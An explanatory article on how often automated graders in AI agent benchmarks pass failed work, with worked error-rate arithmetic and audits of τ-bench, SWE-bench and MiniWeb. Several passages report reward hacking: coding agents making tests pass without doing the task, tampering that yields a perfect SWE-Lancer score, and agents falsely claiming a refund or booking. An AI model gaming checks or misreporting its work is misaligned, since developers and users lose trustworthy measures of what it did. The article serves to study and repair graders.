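# False-positive rates of automated graders in agent benchmarks and training environments

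## How automated graders decide that an agent succeeded

An automated grader is a program, sometimes a language model, that decides whether an AI agent completed a task. An agent is a language model that works over many steps with tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Developers run agents on far more tasks than people could check by hand, so they rely on graders' results to compare models and train new ones. A grader produces a false positive when it passes an agent that did not complete the task, and a false negative when it fails one that did.

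*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable flight and get the money back. The agent should look up the booking, apply the airline's rules and refuse. The grader compares the airline's database at the end with the one a correct agent would leave behind. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that only returns an empty answer passes this task. It passes because a correct refusal also leaves the database unchanged, and the task doesn't require any particular words in the reply.

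### From task text to verdict

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first step to the final message. Yao and colleagues print a successful run in full. The task text describes a customer, Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, no earlier than 11 a.m. and as cheaply as possible. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She would like to pay with her two travel certificates or, if the airline accepts only one, with the larger certificate and a credit card. The agent never sees this text, but another language model reads it and plays the customer. The agent has the airline's policy document and a set of database tools, and must get the details of the request by talking to the customer.

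The agent asks for her user ID, reads her profile and searches for direct flights. It finds two, which leave before dawn or shortly after, and she turns them down. The agent then searches for routes with one stop, and she picks a pair of flights through Atlanta for $255. She asks to use both certificates, but the policy allows only one per booking, so the agent proposes charging $250 to the larger certificate and $5 to the card. She agrees. The agent calls the booking tool, which writes a reservation into the database, and tells her in its final message that it has booked the flight.

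After the run, a grader might check the final state or the final message. The final state is the condition of the environment when the agent stops, here the contents of the database. The final message is what the agent tells the user. The two may not match. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example, in which an agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the reservation exists.

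τ-bench computes its verdict as a product, r = r_action × r_output, in which each factor is 0 or 1. The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the annotated correct actions would produce. The factor r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain every required piece of text. For Mia Li the annotation holds a single booking, with the right flights, the right split of the payment, and three bags of which she pays for none, because she is a gold member. The booking tool does not check the baggage allowance, so an agent that charged her for a bag would have made the booking but left a different database, and failed.

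Her task has no required text, so r_output is 1 whatever the agent writes, and the final message did not affect the verdict. If the agent had claimed a booking it never made, it would have failed because the reservation was missing. But under the same rule, an agent on the refund task would pass if it left the database unchanged and told the customer that her money was on its way.

Yao and colleagues describe a pass under their rule as perhaps "necessary but not sufficient". The policy requires an agent to ask the customer for confirmation before processing a return, but the database does not record whether the agent asked, so an agent that skipped this step could still pass.

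### Four kinds of grader

Programming benchmarks mostly grade with unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and check the results. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives agents real bug reports from public Python projects. A code change passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the ones that already did. These tests only show how the program behaves on the inputs someone chose to include, which can be weak evidence that the code is correct. Zhu and colleagues describe an example from seaborn, a plotting library that had a bug in how it fitted curves to data with missing values. The project's test uses data with values missing from the same rows in both columns, x and y. One AI-written patch removed the missing values from each column separately and stopped with an error if the two columns then differed in length. The patch passed because the columns in the test always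 end up the same length, but it fails with an error on data with a value missing only from x.

Some benchmarks generate test inputs at random (fuzz testing). This checks the code on more inputs, but the extra inputs help only where the correct output depends on the input. The function relu returns zero for every negative number, so code that always returns zero would pass a test whose random inputs were all negative.

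Text matching suits tasks whose result is an answer. Whole-string matching accepts only the expected answer, while substring matching looks for it anywhere in the reply. In one τ-bench shop task, the customer wants to know how much money she would save in each of two ways, and the grader searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". Because the search ignores meaning, it would find both strings even in a reply that attached each amount to the wrong option or denied that the amounts were right. Whole-string matching is stricter and tends to make the opposite error, rejecting a right answer in unexpected words.

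State comparison, the method that graded Mia Li's booking, inspects what the agent left behind. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop computer, uses scripts that check files, application settings and database contents after the agent stops. An agent can't easily mislead such a grader by claiming success, because the grader doesn't read what the agent says. But the grader also doesn't check how the final state came about, or anything outside the part it compares. OSWorld's scripts check only what is relevant to the task, and Zhu and colleagues note that an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass. τ-bench avoids this problem by comparing the entire database, but that requires every task to have exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues rewrote their instructions over repeated trial runs to meet this requirement. Even so, a good solution can differ from the expected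 one. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, and served the customer better than the annotated solution did, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

A model-based judge is a language model that receives the task and the agent's answer, usually with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and decides whether the agent succeeded. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses one for some of its questions. One question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 53 minutes (45 walking and 8 driving), and the judge accepted it. Judges can recognise a correct answer however it is worded, which string matching cannot do. But a judge's verdict may change when it grades the same answer again, and developers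 can measure its accuracy only by comparing it with human graders. A judge also has only the evidence in its prompt, so if it receives only the agent's final message, it cannot check whether a reservation exists.

Benchmarks often combine these methods, as τ-bench does when it multiplies a state comparison by a text match. Under any combination, false negatives are easier to notice than false positives. Anthropic advises developers to treat a task that no run passes as a sign of a broken task, not an incapable agent. A lenient grader gives no such sign, because its tasks look like tasks the agent can do. Reviewers also tend to focus on failures. When Yao and colleagues examined 115 runs of their shop tasks, they reviewed the 40 failures by hand and traced four of them to faulty instructions, but their breakdown does not cover the 75 passes. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute,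 now analyses transcripts, the step-by-step records of runs, alongside its pass rates, but it too describes the danger that bugs make an agent look weaker than it is. Transcripts can also expose false positives, but only if someone reads those of the runs that passed.

### One verdict, two uses

Yao and colleagues call their grader's verdict a "reward", a term from reinforcement learning, and average it over tasks to obtain the benchmark score. Using the same number as both a reward and a score is typical. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in well-rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the grader's verdict on the finished run, so any grader that can score a benchmark can also supply an outcome reward.

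A false positive in a benchmark distorts a published score, but anyone who kept the runs can grade them again. In training, it has already altered the model by the time anyone notices. An outcome reward also credits every step of a passing run, including lookups, wrong turns and the closing message, whether or not the step helped. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding agents that, during training, found ways to make the tests pass without building what the task asked for.

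### Outcome validity and task validity

Inferring an agent's skill from a benchmark score requires two assumptions, which Zhu and colleagues call outcome validity and task validity. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a pass if, and only if, the agent succeeded at the task. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if, and only if, it has the skill that the designers set out to test.

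When outcome validity fails, the grader either passes bad work, as with the seaborn patch, or fails good work, as with Opus 4.5. When task validity fails, either a shortcut lets an unskilled agent succeed or an obstacle stops a skilled one. Such an obstacle arose in OSWorld when live websites changed after its release and broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section.

Zhu and colleagues classify the do-nothing agent's pass in two ways. Their introduction treats it as a failure of task validity, since the agent passes without knowing any ticketing rules. Their item-by-item assessment places the problem under outcome validity. In that assessment, τ-bench satisfies all ten checks on task validity but fails four of the eight that apply to its outcome validity, two of them because some tasks have an empty expected result. The right classification depends on how the task is defined. The idle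 agent succeeds, though without skill, if the task is to leave the booking unchanged, but its pass is a false positive if the task is to deal with a customer who wants a refund. The second reading fits the benchmark better, because its policy requires agents to deny requests that break the rules, and an agent that never replies to the customer has not denied the request.

The definitions come with a checklist, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in July 2025. To build it, Zhu and colleagues listed 78 benchmarks that eight large AI developers had used for models released between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. They narrowed these to 17 that test agents and assessed ten in depth, choosing popular, open-source ones that between them cover the main skills and grading methods. A benchmark earned one point for each check that it satisfied. Seven of the ten had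 flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results. The detailed assessments give this distribution:

| Benchmark | What agents do | How it grades | Outcome validity | Task validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fix reported bugs | unit tests | flawed | no flaw found |
| SWE-Lancer | freelance programming | end-to-end tests | flawed | flawed |
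| KernelBench | write code for graphics processors | random test inputs | flawed | flawed |
| BIRD | write database queries | comparison of query results | flawed | flawed |
| Cybench | hacking exercises | answer matching | no flaw found | no flaw found |
| MLE-bench | machine-learning competitions | competition ranking | no flaw found | flawed |
| GAIA | answer research questions | answer matching | no flaw found | flawed |
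| τ-bench | customer service | text matching, state comparison | flawed | no flaw found |
| WebArena | tasks on websites | text matching, state comparison, judge | flawed | flawed |
| OSWorld | tasks on a desktop computer | state comparison | flawed | flawed |

The "seven of ten" figure counts benchmarks that failed at least one check, not benchmarks with inflated scores, and the checks vary greatly in importance. The only point MLE-bench lost on task validity was for not stating the versions of tools such as Python in its prompt, which does not cause wrong answers to pass. The broken websites in OSWorld lowered scores. The ten benchmarks were not a random sample, and their maintainers may have repaired some of the faults since. A more relevant finding for false positives is that nine of the ten had published no result for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. GAIA, the exception,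 had reported how a plain search engine performed.

### Misjudgement and tampering

In all the false positives above, the grader ran as designed, on evidence that nobody had interfered with, and reached the wrong verdict. This is misjudgement, and it can happen without any cunning by the agent, as it did with the idle airline agent. Tampering is a different fault, in which an agent interferes with the grading itself so that the verdict no longer depends on the work. CAISI's term "grader gaming" covers both, since it includes any solution that scores highly without solving the intended task.

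The two faults should be counted separately because they need different repairs. Better isolation between agent and grader stops tampering, but it would not have helped with the refund task, where the grader needs better evidence or a better rule. A combined error rate would also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer by tampering, without solving a single task. That score doesn't measure how often SWE-Lancer's tests accept wrong code when no one has tampered with them.

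## Choosing an error rate and estimating it

Three published figures for how often DeepSWE, a benchmark for programming agents, accepts wrong code range from 0.9% to 43.5%. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write code changes designed to pass each task's tests without doing the work, and it succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Rajan also examined 1,344 passing changes from five high-scoring models and counted 12 as wrong (0.9%). For comparison, Rajan cites another audit, TestJack, which refuted 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it checked.

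A false-positive rate is the share of unsuccessful runs that the grader passes, so an auditor who looks only at passes can't calculate it. None of these figures is DeepSWE's false-positive rate, because the 8.0% is a share of tasks and the 0.9% and 43.5% are shares of passes.

### Four measures from one table

Suppose a grader has judged 1,000 runs, and an auditor knows which of them really succeeded:

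| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Unsuccessful runs | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate, f⁺, is the share of unsuccessful runs that the grader passes, here 60 out of 400, or 15%. The false-negative rate, f⁻, is the share of successful runs that the grader fails, here 30 out of 600, or 5%. These rates measure the grader's errors on bad and good work separately, so they are the ones to use when choosing between graders.

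The false discovery rate is the share of passes that went to unsuccessful runs, here 60 out of 630, or 9.5%. It matters most to people who keep only the passes, for example to train a model on them.

Score inflation is the reported success rate minus the true one. The grader reports 63% and the true rate is 60%, so the inflation is 3 points. Leaderboard readers care about this number, but wrong passes and wrong fails cancel each other out. If the grader had failed 60 of the successful runs instead of 30, the score would have been exactly right despite 120 wrong verdicts.

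An auditor needs counts for each task to calculate the last measure, the share of tasks whose grader accepts at least one wrong solution, but the table gives only totals. Suppose the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. The 60 wrong passes could all come from six tasks whose graders accept anything, which would make the share 6%, or from 60 tasks with one wrong pass each, which would make it 60%. The table would show the same totals in both cases, but the first would require repairing six bad graders and the second would require repairing 60 graders with smaller flaws.

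This share also depends on how hard someone searches for wrong solutions that pass. More attempts can raise the share but can't lower it, because a task still counts once one such solution has been found. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the share rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when Rajan used a stronger attacking model on the same tests. Rajan concludes that such a rate "describes the tests and the attacker together".

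### How many passes are wrong

The false-positive rate and the false discovery rate are linked by the agent's true success rate, p. Out of all runs, a share p succeeds, and the grader passes 1 − f⁻ of those. That gives p(1 − f⁻) correct passes. The remaining 1 − p of the runs are unsuccessful, and the grader passes f⁺ of them, which adds (1 − p)f⁺ wrong passes. The share of passes that are correct is therefore

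p(1 − f⁻) / [p(1 − f⁻) + (1 − p)f⁺].

In the worked table, precision is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.06), or 90.5%, and the false discovery rate is the other 9.5%. The denominator is the reported success rate, which Fiedler (2026) writes the same way for model-based judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Subtracting the true success rate p from the reported rate gives the inflation, (1 − p)f⁺ − p·f⁻.

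The success rate makes a large difference. Take a grader that never fails good work and passes 10% of bad work:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Inflation | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.5 points | 66% |
| 20% | 28% | 8 points | 29% |
| 60% | 64% | 4 points | 6% |
| 90% | 91% | 1 point | 1% |

On tasks that the agent rarely completes, about two in three passes are wrong, even though the grader catches 90% of bad work. A low false discovery rate is also weak evidence of a good grader, because a grader that passed everything would have a rate of only 10% on an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

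An imperfect grader also inflates weaker agents' scores more, which narrows the gaps between agents. The true scores of the agents in the top and third rows differ by 55 points, but their leaderboard scores differ by 49.5. All of these figures assume that f⁺ is the same for every agent, which may not be true of a real grader.

### Choosing the reference verdict

The discussion so far has assumed that the auditor knows which runs succeeded. In practice someone must choose a reference verdict, a more careful judgement to compare with the grader's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of graders used in training, notes that this choice involves deciding what the task is. A correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but not if only the answer counts. The airline agent that did nothing raised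 the same problem.

For code, auditors often use a larger set of tests as the reference. But those tests can be faulty too, so a program that fails them isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short Python exercises that came with about three tests each, then ran the programs against roughly a hundred extra tests per exercise. For one of the models, 2,821 programs earned a reward but failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all of them under written rules, with people settling how the rules applied, and confirmed a real bug in 47.57%. Counting every failure on the extra tests as a false positive would have roughly doubled the false-positive count.

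The estimated error rate varied even more for the 1,344 passing DeepSWE changes, falling as the standard for counting an error rose. When Rajan ran them beside the reference patch, 542 (40%) behaved differently from it on something the instructions required. Two models then screened these cases and agreed that 47 (3.5%) were wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 of those (0.9% of all the changes), judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Counting all the undecided cases as wrong would raise the rate to 2.0%. Rajan treats 0.9% as a lower bound, and no person labelled any of these cases.

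TestJack uses a different standard. It writes new tests for requirements that a passing change may violate, and keeps only the tests that the reference patch passes. The difference in standards probably explains part of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5%, but TestJack also examined different models and runs, so how much it explains is unknown.

Human judgement is the usual alternative for non-programming tasks, though human labels can also be too lenient. With any reference, it helps to write down the labelling rule before labelling starts and to allow "unclear" as an answer. The auditor can then report how much the unclear cases might change the result.

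### Sampling passes and fails

The audit that takes the least work re-checks only the passes, since all the false positives are there. In the worked example, it would find 60 wrong passes among 630, which gives the correct false discovery rate. The false-positive rate is the same 60 divided by the number of unsuccessful runs, and most of those are among the fails, which this audit does not check.

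If the auditor knows there were 370 fails and assumes all were deserved, the estimated false-positive rate is 60 out of 430, or 14%. This is a lower bound, because any wrongly failed run among the 370 makes the true denominator smaller. If the grader had issued 5,000 fails, the same 60 wrong passes would give a rate of only about 1%. For a published collection that contains only passing runs, such as many training sets, the auditor doesn't know the number of fails.

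An audit that checks only failed runs can't estimate false positives among the runs that graders passed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had failed and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the grader rejected good work or because the task was broken. They acknowledge that their sample has this limit. It doesn't give a false-negative rate either, since that would require the number of successful runs that the graders passed.

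An auditor therefore needs to sample both passes and fails. A simple random sample would work, but it may catch very few errors if they are rare. The auditor can instead grade every run with a second automated grader and label a larger share of the runs on which the two graders disagree. This over-represents difficult cases, so each labelled run needs a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number labelled in that group. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) used such weights to check an automated text matcher. The reviewers read every output the matcher had flagged and the 15 unflagged outputs with the most overlap. For one model, they then drew 20 at random from the remaining 61, so each of the 20 counted as 3.05 outputs.

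Weighting works even if the second grader is poor. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about groups formed from a model's own confidence, which only divide up the outputs. Random sampling within each group and correct weights make the estimate valid. Poorly chosen groups waste labels but don't bias the estimate.

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, applied this method to MiniWeb, a benchmark of tasks on 65 artificial websites. It has two graders. One is a set of programs that check the log of requests to the website, and the other is a model-based judge that also sees screenshots. Ten agents had produced 3,759 runs, of which a person labelled 120:

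| Graders' verdicts | Runs | Labelled | Runs each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 41 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 75 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Only the programs pass | 81 | 24 | 3.4 |

Pham-Dinh and colleagues report that the judge was right on 92.2% of runs after weighting. That figure combines both kinds of error, but their counts are detailed enough to separate the two. The person found no wrong passes among the 30 runs that both graders had passed, and 2 among the 36 that only the judge had passed. Scaled up to all 187 runs that only the judge passed, that is about 10 wrong passes. Of the 30 runs that both graders had failed, 27 were unsuccessful, which scales up to about 2,030. Adding the few from the other groups gives roughly 2,060 unsuccessful runs, so the judge's false-positive rate is about 0.5%.

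Without the weights, the estimate would have been 2 wrong passes among about 35 unsuccessful runs, or nearly 6%. This is more than ten times the weighted estimate, because the sample was full of disagreements. The weighted counts also show that the judge's main fault was being too strict. It passed 38% of the runs, while the true success rate was about 45%, so its score inflation was negative. This last estimate is shaky because most of the gap depends on three labelled runs that both graders wrongly failed.

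Oversampling doesn't always produce enough errors to study. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tested a scanner that looks for violations in run records. The plan was to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records per benchmark, but the reviewers struggled to find the 100 confirmed violations they wanted. Their estimate of how many violations the scanner catches remained imprecise.

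### Labels and intervals

At least two people should label the runs, working independently and without seeing the grader's verdict, which might sway them. In the MiniWeb audit, a second person labelled all 120 runs, and the two agreed on 93.2% of the 111 runs where neither was unsure. Their kappa was 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two people who disagree on 7% of runs can't establish that a judge's false-positive rate is 0.5% rather than, say, 2%.

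To save human effort, Dong and colleagues first had two models from different companies label all 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. Checking some of the agreed runs matters because two models can make the same mistake, which a review of disagreements alone would miss.

A sample gives only an estimate, so the auditor should report an interval with it. Estimating a false-positive rate of 15% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 200 independent unsuccessful runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have to attempt about 2,000 tasks to produce that many.

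If an auditor finds no errors in n independent unsuccessful runs, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 3/n. When the true rate is f, the chance that the grader correctly fails all n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of f at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, f is about 3/n. The upper bound is therefore about 1% if there are no errors in 300 unsuccessful runs, and about 10% if there are none in 30.

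The same arithmetic applies to the 30 MiniWeb runs that both graders had rightly passed. Up to 10% of the 1,235 runs that both graders passed, or about 124, could still have been passed wrongly. If they were, the judge's false-positive rate would be about 6%, not 0.5%. Labels find the most errors among runs on which the graders disagreed, but the large uncertainty here comes from runs on which they agreed. The auditor would have to label several hundred of these to remove it.

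These calculations treat runs as independent, but runs of the same task usually aren't. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, so ten wrong passes on one task may reflect a single fault. Zhang accounted for this and reported a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5% for the 47.57% rate of confirmed bugs. If the 2,821 programs had been independent, the interval would have been only about 46% to 49%.

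The usual way to allow for this is a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. It draws tasks at random from the audited set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the set contains. It keeps all the labelled runs of each task together, recalculates the rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the audit found no errors, every repetition gives zero, so the 3/n rule is the better choice. A cautious value for n is the number of tasks rather than the number of runs.

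An auditor can also reduce the problem in advance by spreading the labels over more tasks. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office work, drew 240 of its 1,440 agent outputs for human review, with at most two from any task. It kept outputs that scored zero in the draw, including those where the agent delivered nothing.

### One grader, different agents

A grader's false-positive rate depends on the kind of incorrect work it judges. To test the two MiniWeb graders, Pham-Dinh and colleagues recorded people doing the tasks correctly and made two kinds of failed run from the recordings. One kind was empty, and the other stopped just before the last required step. Neither grader passed any of the 183 empty runs, but each passed 6 of the 182 that stopped short, a false-positive rate of 3.3%.

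Agents differ in the same way. A weak agent's code may crash at once, which any test will catch. A stronger agent is more likely to fail as the seaborn patch did, with code that works on every input the project's developers thought to test. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a model-based grader that had no reference answer. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. The false discovery rate, which is the share of passed answers that are wrong, need not rise with it. If the model's success rate had risen from 20% to 60% and the grader had passed every correct answer, the false discovery rate would have fallen from 56% to 36%.

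False-negative rates also vary. In the same experiment, the grader rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter, so a change in the mix of tasks alone would change its overall false-negative rate.

This causes trouble when someone uses known error rates to correct a score. The correction solves the formula for the reported success rate backwards:

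p = (reported rate − f⁺) / (1 − f⁺ − f⁻).

In the worked table this gives (0.63 − 0.15) / 0.80, or 60%, as it should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from answers that both people and the judge have labelled, and requires the interval around the corrected score to cover the uncertainty in those labels as well as in the test results. The denominator, known as the index J, is close to zero for a poor judge, so dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the rates.

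Fiedler shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but a judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's two error rates added up to about 0.91 on Gemma's answers and 0.62 on Qwen's, so no shared pair of rates could fit both models. When Fiedler applied the formula with separate rates for each model, the interval for the difference ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method, which starts from each model's human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, correctly ranked Gemma first but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

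An agent changes during training, but Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They recommend measuring both rates on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

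## Testing state checks with an agent that does nothing

Running an agent that does nothing is the easiest way to look for false positives, because nobody has to label the runs. The agent completes no ordinary task, so a pass usually reveals a fault. A pass is harder to interpret when the grader compares states, because some requests should leave the state unchanged. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of the original τ-bench. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 35%.

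### How a state comparison reaches its verdict

Each τ-bench task starts from a fixed database of customers, flights and bookings. The agent works on one copy, and applying the annotated correct actions to another gives the expected final state.

An agent passes the state check if the database it leaves matches the expected final database. An agent that does nothing leaves the starting database unchanged, so it passes exactly those tasks in which the expected final database is the same as the starting one.

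Booking a flight adds a reservation, so the expected final state Sₑ differs from the initial state S₀ and an idle agent fails. In the refund task, a correct agent only reads the database before refusing the refund, so Sₑ equals S₀ and an idle agent passes.

Zhu and colleagues count 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (38%) and 7 of its 115 retail tasks (6%) as intentionally unsolvable. The do-nothing agent passes only these tasks. It no longer beats leading models. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini-3-Flash scores 82% to 94% on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench.

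τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Yao and colleagues introduced it to measure reliability, and found that even the best agents of 2024 fell below 25% on the retail tasks when k was eight. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so it keeps its 38% and 6% however large k is. On the airline tasks its lead over GPT-4o could therefore only stay the same or grow.

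The unsolvable tasks can still detect an agent that gives in to a customer. They require no particular text, so an agent can fail them only by changing the database. GPT-4o's 35% amounts to 17 or 18 airline tasks, fewer than the 19 that an idle agent passes, so GPT-4o must have failed at least one of those 19 on average. However, the tasks can't distinguish an agent that refuses properly from one that never answers.

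### Whether the idle agent's pass is an error

One can defend the pass on the grounds that the customer was not entitled to a refund and did not get one. Comparing only the final state also makes sense because, as Keren and colleagues point out, many different sequences of actions can be correct if they lead to the target state.

The pass is arguably a false positive because the customer never got an answer. An agent that falsely promised her the money would also pass, though it seems wrong to say that agent completed the task.

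The measured error rate depends on whether doing nothing counts as success on an unsolvable task. If it doesn't, the idle agent failed all 50 airline tasks and the grader wrongly passed 19 of them, a false-positive rate of 38%. If it does, the grader made no errors, because it correctly passed the agent on the 19 unsolvable tasks and failed it on the other 31. Auditors who publish an error rate for such a benchmark have to state which definition of success they used.

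Designers can avoid much of the dispute by checking more than the database. They could require the agent to look up the booking, or to tell the customer that the airline will not refund it. The checks would give these verdicts on the refund task, assuming that each works perfectly:

| What the agent does | State only | State and lookup | State and refusal message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pass | fail | fail |
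| Promises a refund without looking anything up | pass | fail | fail |
| Refuses without looking anything up | pass | fail | pass |
| Looks up the booking but never replies | pass | pass | fail |
| Looks up the booking and refuses | pass | pass | pass |
| Issues the refund | fail | fail | fail |

Either extra check would fail the idle agent, but only the message check would confirm that the customer got the right answer. The agent that refuses without a lookup guessed the right answer, which is a success if only the outcome counts and a failure if the benchmark is meant to test whether agents consult the records.

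Both checks can also reject good work. An agent may learn the fare type from a different tool than the one listed in the annotation, or refuse in words that a text search misses. Yao and colleagues suggested using a language model to check whether the agent had followed the rules. This would handle varied wording but add the model's own errors.

Another option is to make the agent's steps leave a record. In one task from τ²-bench's banking domain, a customer asks whether her spending has earned a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent must first verify her identity, and it logs the check in the database with a tool call. In *Veritas*, a study of automatically written graders, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deleted only that call and its result from a successful run. The customer still gave her date of birth and address, and her application for a new card was still in the database. The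 benchmark's grader failed the edited run because the record of the check was missing. A grader written by a coding agent passed it because it accepted the conversation as proof of the check.

A benchmark could handle refusals the same way, with a tool that logs each refused request and the reason. The expected database would then differ from the starting one, so an idle agent would fail. An agent could still log a refusal and tell the customer something else, so the log would not fully replace a check on the agent's message.

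### Three requirements for a state check

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues sets three requirements for graders that compare states. The idle agent tests only the requirement that the target state should be hard to reach by accident.

The expected result must include every acceptable final state, because leaving one out produces false negatives. An agent asked to attack a website, for example, might succeed in several ways, and the grader has to accept each of them. Zhang and colleagues describe a false negative in an airline task where a customer with silver membership wants to use her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one free bag, but a coding agent without access to that policy wrote a grader that rejected the correct booking.

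The grader must also check states that should not have changed. τ-bench does this, but OSWorld does not. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks that marks particular changes as unauthorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11 a.m., and some attendees are from outside the company. A grader that checked only the meeting's time would pass an agent that moved it but also sent those attendees invitations the user had not requested.

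Comparing the state before and after the run can expose such extras, because the differences include everything the agent added, altered or deleted in the compared data. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to grade 224 tasks in workplace software, including Slack and Google Calendar. An idle agent cannot test whether a grader catches unrequested changes, because it makes none. The auditor needs a run that completes the task and then makes one unrequested change.

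Finally, the target state must be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by accident or with a trivial change. τ-bench's refusal tasks fail this requirement completely, because the target is the starting state. Designers can fix this by combining a request that the agent must refuse with one that it must carry out. For example, the silver member asks for a new booking and also asks the agent to remove a passenger from an existing reservation, which the policy forbids. The expected database contains the unchanged reservation and the new booking, so an agent that does nothing fails. A state comparison would still pass an agent that made the booking and ignored the other request.

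An agent that does nothing can also leave behind something that looks like a finished product. A task in TB-Science, a benchmark of scientific programming, asks for a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor signals. The environment includes a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. The official tests check for this placeholder and reject it. Zhang and colleagues found that a coding agent's grader accepted it, because that grader checked only that the program returned a valid position.

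### What later versions repaired

τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) released in June 2025, added telecom tasks in which the customer can act too, for example by restarting a phone. A generator builds these tasks from small actions that a program can verify. According to Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, by the company that develops the benchmark, every completed task leaves a measurable change in the simulated environment. An empty run should therefore fail there, although this describes the design and is not a test result.

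Other repairs dealt with faulty annotations. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton leaves these tasks out of its main results. Keren and colleagues note that τ-bench Verified, a corrected edition, fixed dozens of invalid tasks. These repairs made the benchmark fairer to capable agents, but an idle agent can still pass a task if the corrected answer is to change nothing.

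*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind τ-benchVerified, also shows how strongly scores depend on the actions that change the database. The researchers compared failed runs with successful ones to find where they diverged. Each additional divergence in an action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of passing from 50% to about 7%. Part of this effect comes from the grading method, since a state comparison can only detect changes. An agent that skips a lookup isn't penalized unless it then makes a wrong change.

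Zhang and colleagues tested an empty run on each of 146 airline and banking tasks. It passed the database comparison on 24, all of them airline tasks, and got full marks on 23. The remaining task also required some text in the agent's messages. Because the audit includes banking tasks, it must have used version 1.0.0 of the benchmark, also called τ³-bench, or a later version. According to the Systems Analysis wiki, the maintainers released version 1.0.0 in March 2026, adding corrected task sets and the banking domain.

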